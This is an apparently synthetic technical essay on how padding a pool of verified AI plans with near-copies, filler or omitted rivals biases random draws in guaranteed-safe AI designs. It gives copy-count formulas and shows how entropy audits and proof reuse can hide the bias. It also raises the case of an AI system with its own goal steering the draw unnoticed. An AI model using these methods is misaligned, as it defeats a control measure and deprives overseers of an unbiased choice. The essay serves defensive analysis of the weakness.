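# Padding a pool of verified plans with near-copies to bias a random draw

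## Verified plans, random choice and the person who fills the pool

In some proposals for safe artificial intelligence, an AI system suggests many plans, a checking program proves that each one meets a written safety standard, and a random draw picks one of the plans that passed. The draw is meant to prevent any person or machine from steering the final choice. But whoever writes the list of plans for the draw can enter a favourite many times in slightly altered versions, each with a valid proof. With enough versions on the list, even a fair draw will probably pick one of them.

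A *verified plan* is one that a verifier has shown to meet a safety specification within a stated model of the world. The *pool* is the list of verified plans that go into the draw, and the *selector* is the person or system that decides which ones go in. A *near-copy* of a plan is described differently but does the same or almost the same thing. *Padding* means adding near-copies of a favoured plan to the pool to raise the chance that the draw picks that plan or one of its near-copies. A *class* is a plan together with all its near-copies in the pool, and its *share* is the probability that the draw picks one of its members.

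As an example to keep in mind, take a pool of 100 verified plans that really do differ from one another, one of which, plan A, the selector wants to win. Suppose they are schedules for balancing an electricity grid. The safety specification caps the probability of a blackout and contains nothing about which company earns the money, and plan A happens to enrich a friend of the selector. (The example is invented, and the figures given for it are plain arithmetic that comes from no source.)

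### The guaranteed-safe framework

The idea of a verified plan comes from a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined. Each approach has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world, which can be used to work out the consequences of a given output. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system or its output satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

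"Certificate" can mean several things. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through ad hoc testing and automated attack, to level 10, which is a proof short enough for a human to read and check. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Level 8 requires a known bound on how much of the space of possibilities the checking has covered. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure or, in the best case, a proof that it is zero.

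Even a probability of zero holds only within the world model, which can be wrong. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, so a plan proven to satisfy the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 0.001 and 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90 percent.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach, guaranteed safety by design, among its priorities. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, runs a research programme on it called Safeguarded AI.

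### Why many plans pass

Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification of this kind to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely. They want this in order to relieve the pressure to keep optimising. All plans that completely satisfy the specification are therefore equally good by its standard.

One of their examples shows how large the passing set can be. An AI system translates a program from C into Rust, and the specification requires the new program to do what the old one did and contain none of the listed security flaws. Countless Rust programs meet this specification, because renaming a variable or swapping two lines that don't depend on each other produces a different text that does the same thing and qualifies for the same certificate.

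SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that aim to meet a constraint instead of maximising a quantity, makes a more general argument. A policy is a complete rule for how to act in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Typically only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, will maximise a given objective, while far more will meet a constraint such as "keep the expected result between these two values". In the space of all policies, the set that meets such an interval constraint has full dimension and positive volume. A small enough change to a typical passing policy, in any direction, therefore produces a near-copy that also passes.

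The near-copies pass verification regardless of why anyone submitted them. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the AI system came about. The guarantee holds if the world model and the verifier together establish that the system's output is acceptable, even if nobody understands how the system works. Much of the framework's appeal is that people can use plans from a source they don't trust. But this also means that a certificate doesn't show why someone submitted a plan.

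### Why draw at random

Letting someone choose freely among 100 verified plans can still be dangerous, because "safe" here means "meets the specification", and specifications leave things out. Harm is hard to define formally, so people use proxies. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *A list of core AI safety problems* describes a design that accepts a plan only with a proof that it meets the specification, but notes that the easiest such plan to find may still involve an unacceptable degree of power-seeking. It proposes penalising plans that push the world away from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted.

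A random draw takes away the selector's freedom to choose among passing plans, which the selector could otherwise use to pursue anything the specification omits. In the grid example, a selector with that freedom could pick plan A for the friend's sake, and nobody could find fault with the proof. An AI system with a goal of its own could do the same with less chance of anyone noticing.

Random choice also protects against bad plans that nobody has identified. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. An apple picked at random is very likely fine, even if nobody has inspected it, whereas searching hard for the "best" apple by a flawed standard might turn up a bad one. But picking at random gives no protection if someone who likes rotten apples stocked the heap.

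*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers agents that optimise less strongly for their target and expects them to lose too much performance for the method to be worthwhile. A random draw from a pool loses performance because, if every plan has the same chance, the expected result is only as good as the average plan. A minimum standard for entry reduces this loss but doesn't remove it. SatisfIA treats randomness as one of two ways to use the freedom that a constraint leaves. The other is to apply explicit safety criteria, such as a limit on the agent's impact. The two can be combined by using a criterion to remove plans before the draw, but whoever writes the criterion then gains some of the influence that the draw was meant to take away.

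### Three kinds of draw

The simplest method is the *uniform draw*, which gives every entry in the pool the same chance. With N entries, each has probability 1/N, so plan A starts at 1 percent in a pool of 100. The uniform draw is used to remove all discretion from the last step.

A *satisficing draw* discards every entry that scores below a fixed threshold, then picks uniformly at random from the rest. It is meant for cases where a plan has to be useful as well as safe. The score might be the money a grid schedule saves. If 40 of the 100 plans reach the threshold, each of the 40 has a 2.5 percent chance of being picked.

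The *quantilized draw* also needs a *base distribution*, which is a trusted assignment of probabilities to plans, for instance by how likely a competent human would be to carry each one out. Jessica Taylor proposed this kind of draw while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, describes an agent that ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent of the distribution. The fraction kept is called q. A draw with q = 0.1 takes the best-scoring tenth of the base distribution's probability and multiplies each probability in it by ten, so that they sum to one. In a finite pool where all entries have equal probability, this is a uniform draw from the top tenth of the list.

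A quantilizer is meant to gain from the score while staying fairly close to behaviour that people already trust, and Taylor proved a limit on the expected harm from doing so. A threshold alone doesn't keep an agent close to that behaviour. MIRI mentions the worry that a satisficing agent might build a maximising one, since that is an effective way to clear a threshold. A quantilizer can avoid this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under its base distribution.

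Ties in the score need a rule, especially here, because near-copies tend to score the same. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a definition that handles ties without arbitrary choices. Entries above the cutoff receive their base probability divided by q, and entries exactly at the cutoff split what remains in proportion to their base probabilities. For example, if q = 0.1 and eight plans in the pool of 100 score above the cutoff while five tie at it, each of the eight gets 10 percent and each of the five gets 4 percent, an equal share of the remaining 20 percent.

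Whether padding can bias the draw depends largely on whether the base distribution exists independently of the pool. The finite version counts every entry equally and uses the pool, which the selector wrote, in place of the trusted distribution.

### Four roles and one threat

A random draw can rarely include every plan that could pass verification. SatisfIA points out that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states the world can be in, so any method that scans a large part of them, including naive quantilization, soon becomes intractable. In practice, someone has to choose a shortlist of plans to draw from.

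The process involves four separate jobs. The generator proposes plans. The verifier checks them against the specification and the world model. The selector decides which verified plans enter the pool, and a source of randomness supplies the number that determines which plan is drawn.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft by davidad, first author on the guaranteed-safe framework, describes an early design with most of these pieces. In March 2024, davidad marked the draft as largely outdated. In this design, a learning algorithm finds policies that do well under various weightings of people's preferences, and a verified simulator tests them against pessimistic scenarios. A "bargaining solver" then works out what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects one that could not be made better for anybody without being worse for somebody else. If this step involves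 randomness, the random number comes from a verifiable source like drand, a public service that issues fresh random numbers at regular intervals for anyone to check. The draft has no separate role for deciding which policies reach the solver. Presumably the choice of weightings largely determines this, which would effectively make whoever sets them a selector.

In the threat considered here, the selector decides which verified plans enter the pool and in how many versions. It cannot forge a proof, so every plan in the pool meets the specification. It also cannot alter the specification, the world model or the verifier, or predict or influence the random number. A selector could also leave out rival plans, which is a cruder abuse, but in the running example all 100 distinct plans stay in, so any advantage plan A gains comes from its copies alone. The selector need not be a person. If every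 plan that passes verification enters automatically, the generator fills the pool just by producing more versions of the plans it favours.

### Publishing the pool before the number

A selector who learns the random number before the list of plans is final can rig the draw. If the entries are numbered 1 to 100 and the random number is 37, the selector can put plan A in place 37, and the draw will still look fair. Publishing the whole pool, in order, before the number exists prevents this, provided that the pool's publisher also announces in advance which future issue of the random source will decide the draw. Without that announcement, the selector could ignore unwelcome numbers and wait for one that picks plan A. Davidad's draft calls for verifiable randomness but doesn't mention publishing the candidates first.

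Publishing the list before the number is drawn stops the selector from reacting to the number, but not from padding the pool beforehand. If the selector adds 100 near-copies of plan A to a pool of 100, the published list has 200 entries, 101 of them in A's class, and a fair draw picks from that class slightly more than half the time. Outsiders can search the published list for near-copies, but this helps only if they have the time to look, and the authority to object, before the number arrives.

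### What kind of evidence there is

A parent has already raised this worry in a comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers on the forum LessWrong. The parent's children earn points for trying new foods, and the family argues over which trivial changes to an old food make it a new one. The parent asks whether a superintelligence could produce "thousands of non-substantive variations" of an effective but dangerous action and no variations of the other actions. Another commenter replies that a quantilizer samples from a learned approximation of what trusted people would do, so the superintelligence doesn't write the list of actions.

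That is a good answer where such a distribution exists and the draw uses it, but not for a pool that a selector has put together by hand. The trusted version isn't ready to use, either. A commenter on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem, although commenters under *Explained Simply* think it would be easy to make a rough one by sampling from a language model and drawing from the best samples.

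The concern so far rests on argument, since none of the works named records a case in which an AI system or a human operator padded a pool of verified plans. That is weak reassurance, because none of them describes a working system that draws at random from such a pool, so there may have been nothing to abuse. The prospects for such a system have also changed. ARIA's programme set out in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifying "gatekeepers". By May 2026 its director, Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this was less likely, and the programme had moved £18 million into tools that let fleets of AI agents produce verified work very quickly. If those tools succeed, near-copies with proofs attached will become easy to produce.

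The support for taking padding seriously is therefore indirect. Theory can establish how a given number of copies affects a given draw. Experiments in program synthesis, where software writes many programs to a single specification, offer evidence on how often programs that look different do the same thing. Records of public lotteries show what people do when a second entry improves their odds.

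## How many copies it takes

The pool starts with n distinct verified plans (100 in the grid example), and the selector adds m near-copies of plan A. The pool then has n + m entries, of which 1 + m belong to A's class. We assume for now that everyone agrees which entries are near-copies, and that each near-copy scores so close to A that no rival falls between them.

### The uniform draw

Every entry has the same chance, so A's share is simply the fraction of the pool that its class takes up:

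share = (1 + m)/(n + m)

In a pool of 100 different plans, a uniform random draw has a 1 percent chance of picking any particular plan. If 10 near-copies of one plan are added, that plan and its copies make up 11 of 110 entries, so the chance of drawing one of them is 10 percent. With 98 copies they make up 99 of 198 entries and the chance is 50 percent. With 900 copies they make up 901 of 1,000 entries and the chance is 90.1 percent.

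The first copy nearly doubles A's share, but later copies add less and less. Getting from 90.1 percent to 99 percent takes another 8,900. Turned around, the formula gives the price of any target share p:

m = (pn − 1)/(1 − p)

An even chance therefore requires n − 2 copies, roughly one for every rival. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the pool, which offers some protection if each proof takes a week of computing but very little if it takes a second.

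### The satisficing draw

Here only the plans that reach the threshold count. If k distinct plans reach it, including A, the formula is the same with k in place of n. Suppose 20 of the 100 grid schedules save enough money to qualify. A starts with a 5 percent chance, and adding 18 copies gives it 19 of the 38 entries, an even chance. A demanding threshold reduces the number of copies needed because it excludes most of the rival plans. If only five plans qualify, three copies are enough for an even chance.

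Copying a plan that is below the threshold gains nothing, since the copies fall below it too. Errors in the score could weaken this rule. Suppose A's true score is one standard deviation below the threshold, and each version of A gets its own independent, normally distributed scoring error. Each copy then has about a 16 percent chance of qualifying by luck. Out of 100 copies, about 16 would qualify, and against 20 qualified rivals, one of them would be drawn about 44 percent of the time.

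A related problem arises when a system generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, as in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). The paper uses a standard result that the largest of N independent normal errors is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, or about three for N = 100. Near-copies would probably gain less. They do almost the same thing, so a score computed by simulating their effects should have almost the same error for all of them.

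### The quantilized draw

Now suppose the draw picks at random from only the top tenth of the pool, ranked by score, and A has the highest score. Without copies, the top tenth of 100 entries has ten places, so A has a 10 percent chance of being drawn. Adding ten copies makes the pool 110 entries and the top tenth 11 places, all of which go to A and its copies. The draw is still random, but it can only pick A or something almost identical. In a uniform draw from the whole pool, A and the same ten copies would together have only a 10 percent chance.

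For a general fraction q, the top of the list has q(n + m) places, and A's class fills them all once 1 + m is at least q(n + m). Solving for m gives the condition

m ≥ (qn − 1)/(1 − q)

This is the copy-count formula for the uniform draw with q in place of p. The number of copies that gives A a 10 percent share in a uniform draw makes it certain to win a quantilized draw with q = 0.1. A top-scoring plan needs fewer copies when the draw selects more strongly on the score. Five are enough at q = 0.05, while 98 are needed at q = 0.5.

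Padding also makes Taylor's limit on a quantilizer's expected harm ineffective. MIRI reports that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of relying on the base distribution, because no action becomes more than ten times as likely. If the padded pool serves as the base distribution, A's class makes up 10 percent of it. Ten times that is 100 percent, so the guarantee still holds but no longer limits how likely the quantilizer is to choose from A's class.

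In practice, a quantilizer almost always has to work from a finite list. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tests quantilizers that learn from recorded demonstrations, and points out that they have access only to samples from the base distribution. One of them imitated the top quarter of 380 recordings of a pinball video game. By the formula above, adding 126 copies of the top-scoring recording would have filled that quarter. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, but whoever compiles such a data set is in the same position as the selector.

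### A favourite that isn't the best

A selector's favourite usually won't have the top score. If the favourite, A, ranks 15th out of 100, it starts with no chance, because the top tenth has only ten places. Adding copies of A helps because it lengthens the pool, which increases the number of places in the top tenth. If the number of places stayed at ten, the copies would be useless, since 14 rivals would always rank ahead of them.

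With 40 copies there are 14 places, and the 14 better plans take them all. Past that point every extra place goes to A's class. At 200 copies the pool has 300 entries and 30 places, so the class gets 16 of them and a share of 53 percent. In general, if r rivals score above A and the top fraction has L = q(n + m) places, then

share = min(1 + m, L − r)/L

or zero if L is no larger than r. The better plans never lose their places, so A can approach certainty but not reach it.

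| Copies of A | Uniform draw | Satisficing draw, 20 plans qualify | Quantilized draw, A ranks 1st | Quantilized draw, A ranks 15th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 84% | 100% | 30% |
| 200 | 67% | 91% | 100% | 53% |
| 900 | 90.1% | 98% | 100% | 86% |

A and its 200 copies form a class of 201 entries but get only 16 places, so the other 185 entries only make the pool longer. Any low-scoring verified plans could serve as this *filler*, and they needn't resemble A or one another. With 15 copies and 185 pieces of filler, the selector gets the same 16 places out of 30, but somebody who searches the pool for near-copies of A finds a class of 16 instead of 201.

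Filler helps only a favourite that sits below the cutoff. If A already ranks first, 100 pieces of filler double the number of places and cut its share from 10 percent to 5. In a uniform draw, filler reduces A's chance as any other rival would, and in a satisficing draw it falls below the threshold and changes nothing. Filler could also build up without bad intent. If a generator adds 200 dull but provably safe schedules to the pool, "the top tenth" now covers the best 30 of the original 100 plans, and the draw is far less selective than its designers intended.

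All these calculations assume a selector who knows the scores. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) covers the case where the scores could fall on the entries in any order. It compares a set of options with a larger set that contains several copies of it, to find how often each set has the better chance as the scores move around among the options. When a class of 11 entries competes with a single rival, at least 11 times as many orderings give the better chance to the class as to the rival. This holds for satisficing draws, quantilized draws from a uniform pool, and picking the best of a few random entries. However, the result doesn't give the probability of drawing from the class, and it lets the 11 entries have quite different scores, which near-copies mostly don't.

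### Leaving rivals out

A selector can get similar results by omitting rival plans. Dropping 90 of the 99 rivals leaves a pool of ten, in which a uniform draw gives A a 10 percent chance, the same as adding ten copies of A would. Dropping 98 leaves two plans and an even chance. At first, omission takes more changes to the pool than copying does for the same effect, because one added copy raises A's chance to 1.98 percent while one omission raises it only to 1.01 percent. Both methods take 98 changes to reach 50 percent. One more omission then leaves A alone in the pool and certain to be drawn, which adding copies can't achieve in a uniform draw because the rivals remain.

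Adding copies and leaving out better plans are much more effective together than either is alone. In the earlier case, A ranks 15th and the draw is from the top tenth. If the selector leaves out the 14 better plans, A ranks first in a pool of 86, and adding nine copies of A then fills the top tenth. Those 23 changes make A certain to win, whereas 200 copies alone gave it a little over a 50% chance.

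Padding also leaves evidence in the pool, because anyone who can recognise the copies can find them there. If plans are left out instead, the pool looks like an ordinary short list, and an outsider can't notice the gap without knowing what else passed verification. A defence against omission therefore has to be a rule about what the pool must include.

### Why the verifier doesn't object

The verifier checks separately whether each schedule keeps the probability of a blackout below the limit. The result for one plan doesn't depend on what else is in the pool, even if 900 other plans resemble that one.

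Making copies that pass is easy if the plan has slack, meaning that it meets the specification with room to spare. Suppose the limit on the blackout probability is 1 percent, plan A achieves 0.4 percent, and shifting one generator's start by a minute changes the probability by at most 0.01 percentage points, with these effects at most adding up. The selector can then move the start times of ten generators by up to three whole minutes each, in either direction. The largest total shift is 30 minutes, which raises the probability by at most 0.3 points, so every version stays under the limit. Each generator has seven possible start times, which makes 7¹⁰ versions, about 282 million. A plan that barely meets the limit has less room, because many small changes would push it over. A verifier may also fail to find a proof for some safe versions. But the selector needs only a few hundred successes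 and can discard the failures.

Fairness is hard to write into the specification for a verifier to check, because it is a property of the probabilities across the whole pool and not of any single plan. Fremont and Seshia (2018) met this problem in *Reactive Control Improvisation*, when they set out to build controllers whose specification requires random behaviour. They note that their randomness requirement concerns a system's distribution of behaviours, not an individual behaviour, and that existing specification languages can't express it concisely. So they added a separate constraint that no single behaviour may have a probability above some limit ρ.

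Their example is a patrol drone that must visit four places on a small grid within 30 moves without hitting another drone. With the limit ρ set to 1/5, the drone needs at least five different routes. The lowest ρ their algorithm could achieve was about 2.2 × 10⁻¹², which implies at least about 450 billion routes.

Limiting the probability of each behaviour makes sense for a drone that needs to be hard to intercept, but it wouldn't stop padding, because two routes that differ in a single move count as two behaviours. In a padded pool of 1,000 entries, each entry has a probability of 0.1 percent, which satisfies a limit of ρ = 0.001. The original pool of 100 plans would have failed the same test, because each plan had a probability of 1 percent. Padding therefore makes the draw look more random when each entry is judged separately.

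### Measuring the lost randomness

The glossary page *min entropy*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines min-entropy as −log₂ of the largest probability in a distribution and describes it as a worst-case measure of unpredictability. The min-entropy is 1 bit if the most likely outcome has probability 1/2, and 10 bits if that probability is 1/1,024. Someone guessing the result of the draw does best by naming the most likely outcome, and each extra bit of min-entropy halves the chance of being right.

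The min-entropy of the draw depends on whether the outcomes are entries or classes. In the original pool of 100 distinct plans, it is 6.6 bits either way. After the selector adds 900 copies of A, each of the 1,000 entries has probability 0.001, so the min-entropy over entries rises to about 10 bits. Over classes, it falls to 0.15 bits, because A's class now has probability 0.901. An auditor who counts entries would conclude that the draw had gained more than 3 bits of unpredictability, even though it now selects a plan from A's class about 90% of the time.

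The effect is even stronger in the quantilized draw. If A ranks first and ten copies of it are added, the number of places grows from 10 to 11, and A and its copies fill them all. Min-entropy over entries rises from 3.3 to 3.5 bits, but over classes it drops from 3.3 bits to zero.

A perfect random number generator doesn't prevent the loss of randomness, because the loss comes entirely from entries that are near-copies of the same plan. A published figure for the randomness of a draw is therefore informative only if the publisher says what was counted.

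### A guarantee that counts states

The closest existing theory concerns learning agents with a faulty reward signal. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If the robot always seeks the highest reading, it ends up in the shower. They call this state corrupt because the observed reward differs from the true one.

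Their alternative agent explores every state, picks one uniformly at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold δ, and stays there. They call this a quantilising agent, although in the vocabulary used for pools, a draw from the options above a fixed threshold is a satisficing draw.

The guarantee takes only a few steps. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let S be the number of states, c the number of corrupt ones, and T the number that reach the threshold. In the worst case all the corrupt states reach it and are truly worth nothing. The agent then still lands on an honest state, worth at least δ, with probability 1 − c/T. Everitt and colleagues also assume that good states are plentiful: for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. That makes T at least (1 − δ)S. The best threshold turns out to be δ = 1 − √(c/S), and the average reward lost per step, compared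 with an agent that knows all the true rewards, is at most

1 − (1 − √(c/S))²

If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, the loss is at most about 0.06. Agents that try to maximise reward can lose nearly everything under the same conditions.

The maximum loss depends on c/S, the fraction of states that are corrupt, and replication changes that fraction. If there are 1,000 states and only the shower is corrupt, the formula gives a maximum loss of 0.06. If the shower is then described in 100 slightly different ways, say by where the robot stands on the tiles, and each counts as a state, 100 of the 1,099 states are corrupt, or 9.1 percent. The maximum loss rises to 0.51, although the bathroom hasn't changed.

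Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the designers notice and lower the threshold from 0.97 to 0.70. If they keep the old threshold, the original guarantee provides at least 32 states above it, one of them corrupt. Adding 99 showers makes 131 states, 100 of them corrupt, so the robot ends up in a shower 76 percent of the time and the maximum loss is 0.77. If the replicas are worthless, the assumption that good states are plentiful also fails, and the formula doesn't apply. The theorem is sound only for a fixed list of states and offers no protection when an adversary can write the list.

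The paper's experiments varied the number of good options while keeping one corrupt option. The agent moved around a small grid with one corrupt tile and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each. With the threshold at 0.8, a uniform choice among the tiles above it should earn 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 on average. Over 100 runs, the agent earned about 0.05, 0.50 and 0.77. The last two results are near the prediction given how much the runs varied, but the first is far below it. An ordinary learning agent earned 0.03 or less in all three settings. None of the experiments added copies of the corrupt tile, so the effect of replication remains a deduction from the formula.

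Everitt and colleagues noticed a form of this problem. In one of their examples, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to the same corrupt state. With many actions, methods that add randomness to the choice of action nearly always end up in the corrupt state. Their own agent chooses between the two states, so it goes wrong only half the time, however many actions lead to the corrupt one. They also warn against drawing at random from the policies with high observed reward, since a great many of them might get their reward from the same corrupt state. The draw would then only choose between routes to the same fault. A pool padded with near-copies has the same structure.

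Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to draw states instead of policies. Each policy in the draw gets its own set of states that supply its reward, and no state may belong to two sets. The agent picks a state at random from all the sets together and follows the policy whose set contains it. If a thousand policies depend entirely on the shower, only one of them can have it in its set, and the other 999 don't make the shower more likely to be drawn. The method works because the states are fixed in advance and the agent can tell which of them each policy relies on. Everitt and colleagues offer it for theoretical purposes only, since it requires estimating the value of every stationary policy, meaning every policy whose choice depends only on the current state.

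## When two plans count as one option

A uniform draw gives every entry the same chance, but whether that is fair depends on what counts as an option. In the pool padded with 900 near-copies of plan A, the chance of drawing plan A is 0.1 percent if only the original entry counts as plan A and 90 percent if the near-copies count too.

Economists have argued since 1960 about when two options count as one. R. Duncan Luce had proposed that people pick each option with a probability proportional to its value to them, so the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Gérard Debreu objected with an example that *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) recalls. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose a Debussy quartet or Beethoven's eighth symphony. If we add a second recording of the symphony, with a different conductor, that is just as attractive, Luce's rule gives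 all three options a probability of one third. The quartet's chance has dropped from a half, although the listener likes it as much as before.

The example is better known in a version with buses, which Daniel McFadden made famous, according to Faro's *The Luce model with replicas* (2023). Half the commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. One would expect half the commuters to keep driving and the rest to split between the buses, but under Luce's rule a third would drive and a third would take each bus. With ten colours of bus, only one commuter in 11 would still drive.

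A uniform draw is Luce's rule with all values equal, so adding near-copies of one plan lowers the chance of drawing a different plan, just as adding buses lowers the predicted chance of choosing the car. Debreu was criticising a prediction about how people behave, whereas a lottery only selects a plan, but the arithmetic is the same and the problem is just as hard to fix. Faro's model avoids the bus problem by adding the notion of a replica. To apply this to a pool, someone has to decide which plans are replicas of each other.

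### Paths, rooms and bits

*Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) describes a security robot that can patrol through either of two rooms. The larger room has a million possible paths and the smaller has a thousand. If the robot picks uniformly among all the paths, it enters the larger room 99.9 percent of the time. Its exact path is very hard to guess, with a min-entropy of about 20 bits, but an intruder only needs to know which room the robot will enter, and the min-entropy of that choice is about 0.001 bits.

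The larger room has more paths through it, so a random draw over paths is more likely to pick one that goes through that room, even though nobody padded the list. Gittis and colleagues describe a similar effect in software testing, where a program generates random exchanges between computers on a network. A connection can fail in many more ways than it can end cleanly. Long exchanges also vastly outnumber short ones, so uniform sampling mostly produces long ones.

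To correct for near-copies, a *label function* assigns each path a label from a finite list, such as the room it goes through or the charging station it uses. The designer can then set limits on the probability of each label.

An objection to quantilizers shows that the way plans are written down can matter as much as how many there are. Suppose each strategy is a string of bits, in a code that marks where each string ends, and fair coin flips choose the bits. A 10-bit strategy then has a probability of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit strategy has about one in a million. A quantilizer that keeps the top 2⁻ⁿ of this distribution must do at least as well as the best strategy of at most n bits, because any strategy that short has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, which is enough for the best one to fill the top fraction by itself.

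The reverse is also roughly true. In a long random sequence of strategies, about one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction, so the first such strategy appears after around 2ⁿ tries. If its position is m, the instruction "Use number m in the sequence" takes about n bits to write, plus a constant. An optimiser limited to slightly more than n bits can therefore match the quantilizer. According to the objection, a quantilizer is just an optimiser with a limit on the length of its output.

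That conclusion depends on a base distribution built from description lengths, and is much weaker for one learned from what trusted people do. But the argument does show that when strategies are strings, "the top tenth of strategies" means a tenth of the probability that the code assigns. Keeping the top tenth corresponds to only 3.3 bits. If a new programming language shortens plan A's description by ten bits, A becomes 1,024 times as likely, even if no one adds a copy of it. A ten-bit change can therefore decide a draw, although in the theory of computation it is usually a negligible constant.

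### Four levels of sameness

Two plans can be the same in four senses. They have the same *text* if they match character by character. They have the same *structure* if reordering steps that don't depend on each other, removing idle steps and renaming parts can turn one into the other. They have the same *behaviour* if they produce the same distribution of trajectories in the world model, where a trajectory is the full sequence of recorded events. They have the same *consequences* if they agree on everything the overseer cares about.

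For the grid example, suppose 300 of the 900 near-copies of A are cosmetic (renamed, reordered or with idle steps added), while the other 600 start some generators a few minutes earlier or later. Suppose also that the overseer mainly cares which of five companies earns the most, and that only A and its near-copies favour the friend's company. If every option gets an equal chance, the result depends on the level at which one counts:

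| What counts as one option | Options in the pool | Chance for A's class |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | 1,000 | 90.1% |
| Same structure | 700 | 86% |
| Almost the same behaviour | 100 | 1% |
| Same company earns the most | 5 | 20% |

Counting plans by behaviour defeats padding because all the near-copies count as A. Counting by consequences also defeats it, but raises the friend's company's chance to 20 percent from the 1 percent it had before padding, because a plan alone in its category gains when the draw is by category. The patrol robot has the same problem. Giving each room a probability of one half makes any path through the smaller room 1,000 times as likely as a path through the larger one. A selector could therefore gain as much by influencing the categories as by adding copies.

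### Distances between texts and structures

In practice, plans are seldom exactly the same at any level except text, so one needs a number for how far apart they are. A common distance between texts uses a file compressor. Let C(x) be the compressed length of text x, and xy the two texts joined together. The *normalised compression distance* is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

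If y nearly repeats x, storing it adds almost nothing to the compressed size, so the distance is near zero. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) points out that this distance has trouble with renaming and with changes in how a plan is written down, which are the easiest changes for a selector to make.

Researchers on automated planning have developed structural distances. Their usual aim is to offer a person several plans that really differ, because the computer doesn't know what the person prefers. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, compare plans by the actions they contain, the states they pass through, or the causal links between their steps. The distance between two plans by actions is

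δ(p, p′) = 1 − (number of actions in both plans)/(number of actions in either plan)

This measure ignores order, so a reordered copy has distance zero from the original. But idle steps can easily make a copy count as different. Adding 15 harmless new actions to a plan of 15 different actions produces a copy at distance 0.5 from the original. Two such copies with no idle actions in common are at distance 0.67 from each other, although all three plans do the same thing.

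The uniqueness measure, a stricter test, addresses idle steps by treating two plans as the same if one contains all the other's actions. A selector can get around this by leaving out the original and giving each copy a different idle step, so that no copy contains all the actions of another.

Comparing states avoids some of these problems because it is based on what happens when the plans run, but it needs a simulator and further choices, such as how to compare plans of different lengths. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, two plans have no action in common, so their distance by actions is 1. Their distance by states is 0.72 if each step missing from the shorter plan counts as a complete difference, and 0.5 if we assume the world stays as the shorter plan left it.

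The measures can also disagree about which plans are duplicates. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a delivery problem with crates and trucks. Two 15-step plans are identical except that one uses truck0 and the other truck1. Nine steps in each plan mention the truck, so the plans share six of 24 distinct actions, a similarity of 0.25. Their similarity is 0.79 when measured by states. It is 1 under the paper's proposed measure, which compares the order and timing in which the plans achieve their goals.

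Abdelwahed and colleagues then compare two plans that contain the same 15 actions in a different order, so that one crate reaches its place later. The plans are identical when compared by their actions but different when compared by the order in which they achieve the goals. The researchers regard the truck swap as a mere symmetry and the reordering as a real difference. That seems sensible for someone who wants to know how the deliveries will unfold, but not for someone who suspects that the planner has a stake in truck1.

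### Distances between behaviours

A *behavioural distance* measures how differently two plans act, or how different their effects are, in the world model. Fixing a plan turns a finite world model into a *labelled Markov chain*, a system that moves at random from state to state and emits a label at each step. The labels are whatever the designers chose to record, such as which generators are running.

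If P and Q are the distributions of trajectories under two plans, their *total variation distance* is

d(P, Q) = max over events W of |P(W) − Q(W)| = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

where the sum runs over all trajectories w. The distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two plans give to any one event. As Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, notes, someone who has checked a property of one chain then knows its probability for every chain within distance b, to within b.

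A small total variation distance also makes near-copies easy to certify. Plan A's blackout probability is 0.6 percentage points below the limit, so every plan within a total variation distance of 0.006 of A also meets the limit. The selector can reuse A's proof for each of these plans after bounding its distance from A.

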